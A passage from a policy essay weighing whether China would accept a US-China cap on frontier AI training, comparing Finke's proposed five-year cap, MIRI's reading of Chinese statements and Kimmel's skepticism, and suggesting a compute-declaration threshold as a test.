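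The comparison is weaker than it looks, because fear of nuclear war did not make the strongest states submit to the same checks as everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections of countries that have given up nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. China's record is also mixed, since it accepted monitoring under the test ban mainly after concluding that it needed no more tests. Finke does not check his assumption against China or any other government.

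He recommends a five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct.

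A time limit would make a cap easier for China to accept, because China would not be locked into second place permanently. But the United States would probably still have more chips when the cap ended and could quickly pull ahead again. A right to withdraw creates a similar worry. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and China now blames American missile defence for upsetting the nuclear balance. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably fear that Washington would leave an AI agreement in the same way as soon as it had an advantage to exploit.

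### What Chinese statements of openness prove

MIRI believes China may be willing to negotiate. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from officials and scientists and concludes that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" since at least 2017. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus to be formed as soon as possible. Zeng Yi, a prominent AI scientist, signed a public call to pause large AI experiments.

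Between April and October 2026, MIRI added Xi's July speech on keeping AI under human control and the third edition of the TC260 framework to its collection. Both are good evidence that official concern is growing, but weaker evidence that officials would accept a limit, because neither Xi nor TC260 offered to restrict Chinese training in exchange for American restraint. Zhang and Li spoke of rules for everyone, and Zeng does not speak for the government. MIRI favours a halt and set out to collect encouraging statements, so its collection leaves out the warnings about containment.

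Kimmel, by contrast, thinks China wants to compete at the frontier and is reluctant to offer the openness and restraint that arms control requires. He suggests that Beijing might see Plan A, a proposal for the two countries to declare their computing power and pause training by 2029, as a hidden attempt to contain China. He also notes that either government may want talks only to look responsible or to delay binding rules. On that view, China could make friendly statements and meet regularly while still planning to catch up first.

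If MIRI is right, China would probably answer a serious American proposal with terms of its own, even while it is behind, and the main obstacle would be Washington. If Kimmel is right, China would probably keep endorsing principles and discussing terrorists' misuse of AI, but put off any limit on its laboratories until it is close to parity. China's behaviour in 2026 fits Kimmel's prediction somewhat better, because it accepted a dialogue and an incident channel but offered no limit. However, this is not a fair test of MIRI's prediction, because the United States offered no limit either.

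A modest American offer could help distinguish the two readings. If both countries agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, China would reveal nothing about its existing models, because none released by October had reached that level, but a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover its largest ones. If Beijing accepted the lower threshold, or proposed another that covered its own laboratories, it would show that it was willing to give something up while still behind. A refusal would favour Kimmel's reading, unless Beijing had good reason to think Washington wanted the figures only to tighten its chip controls.
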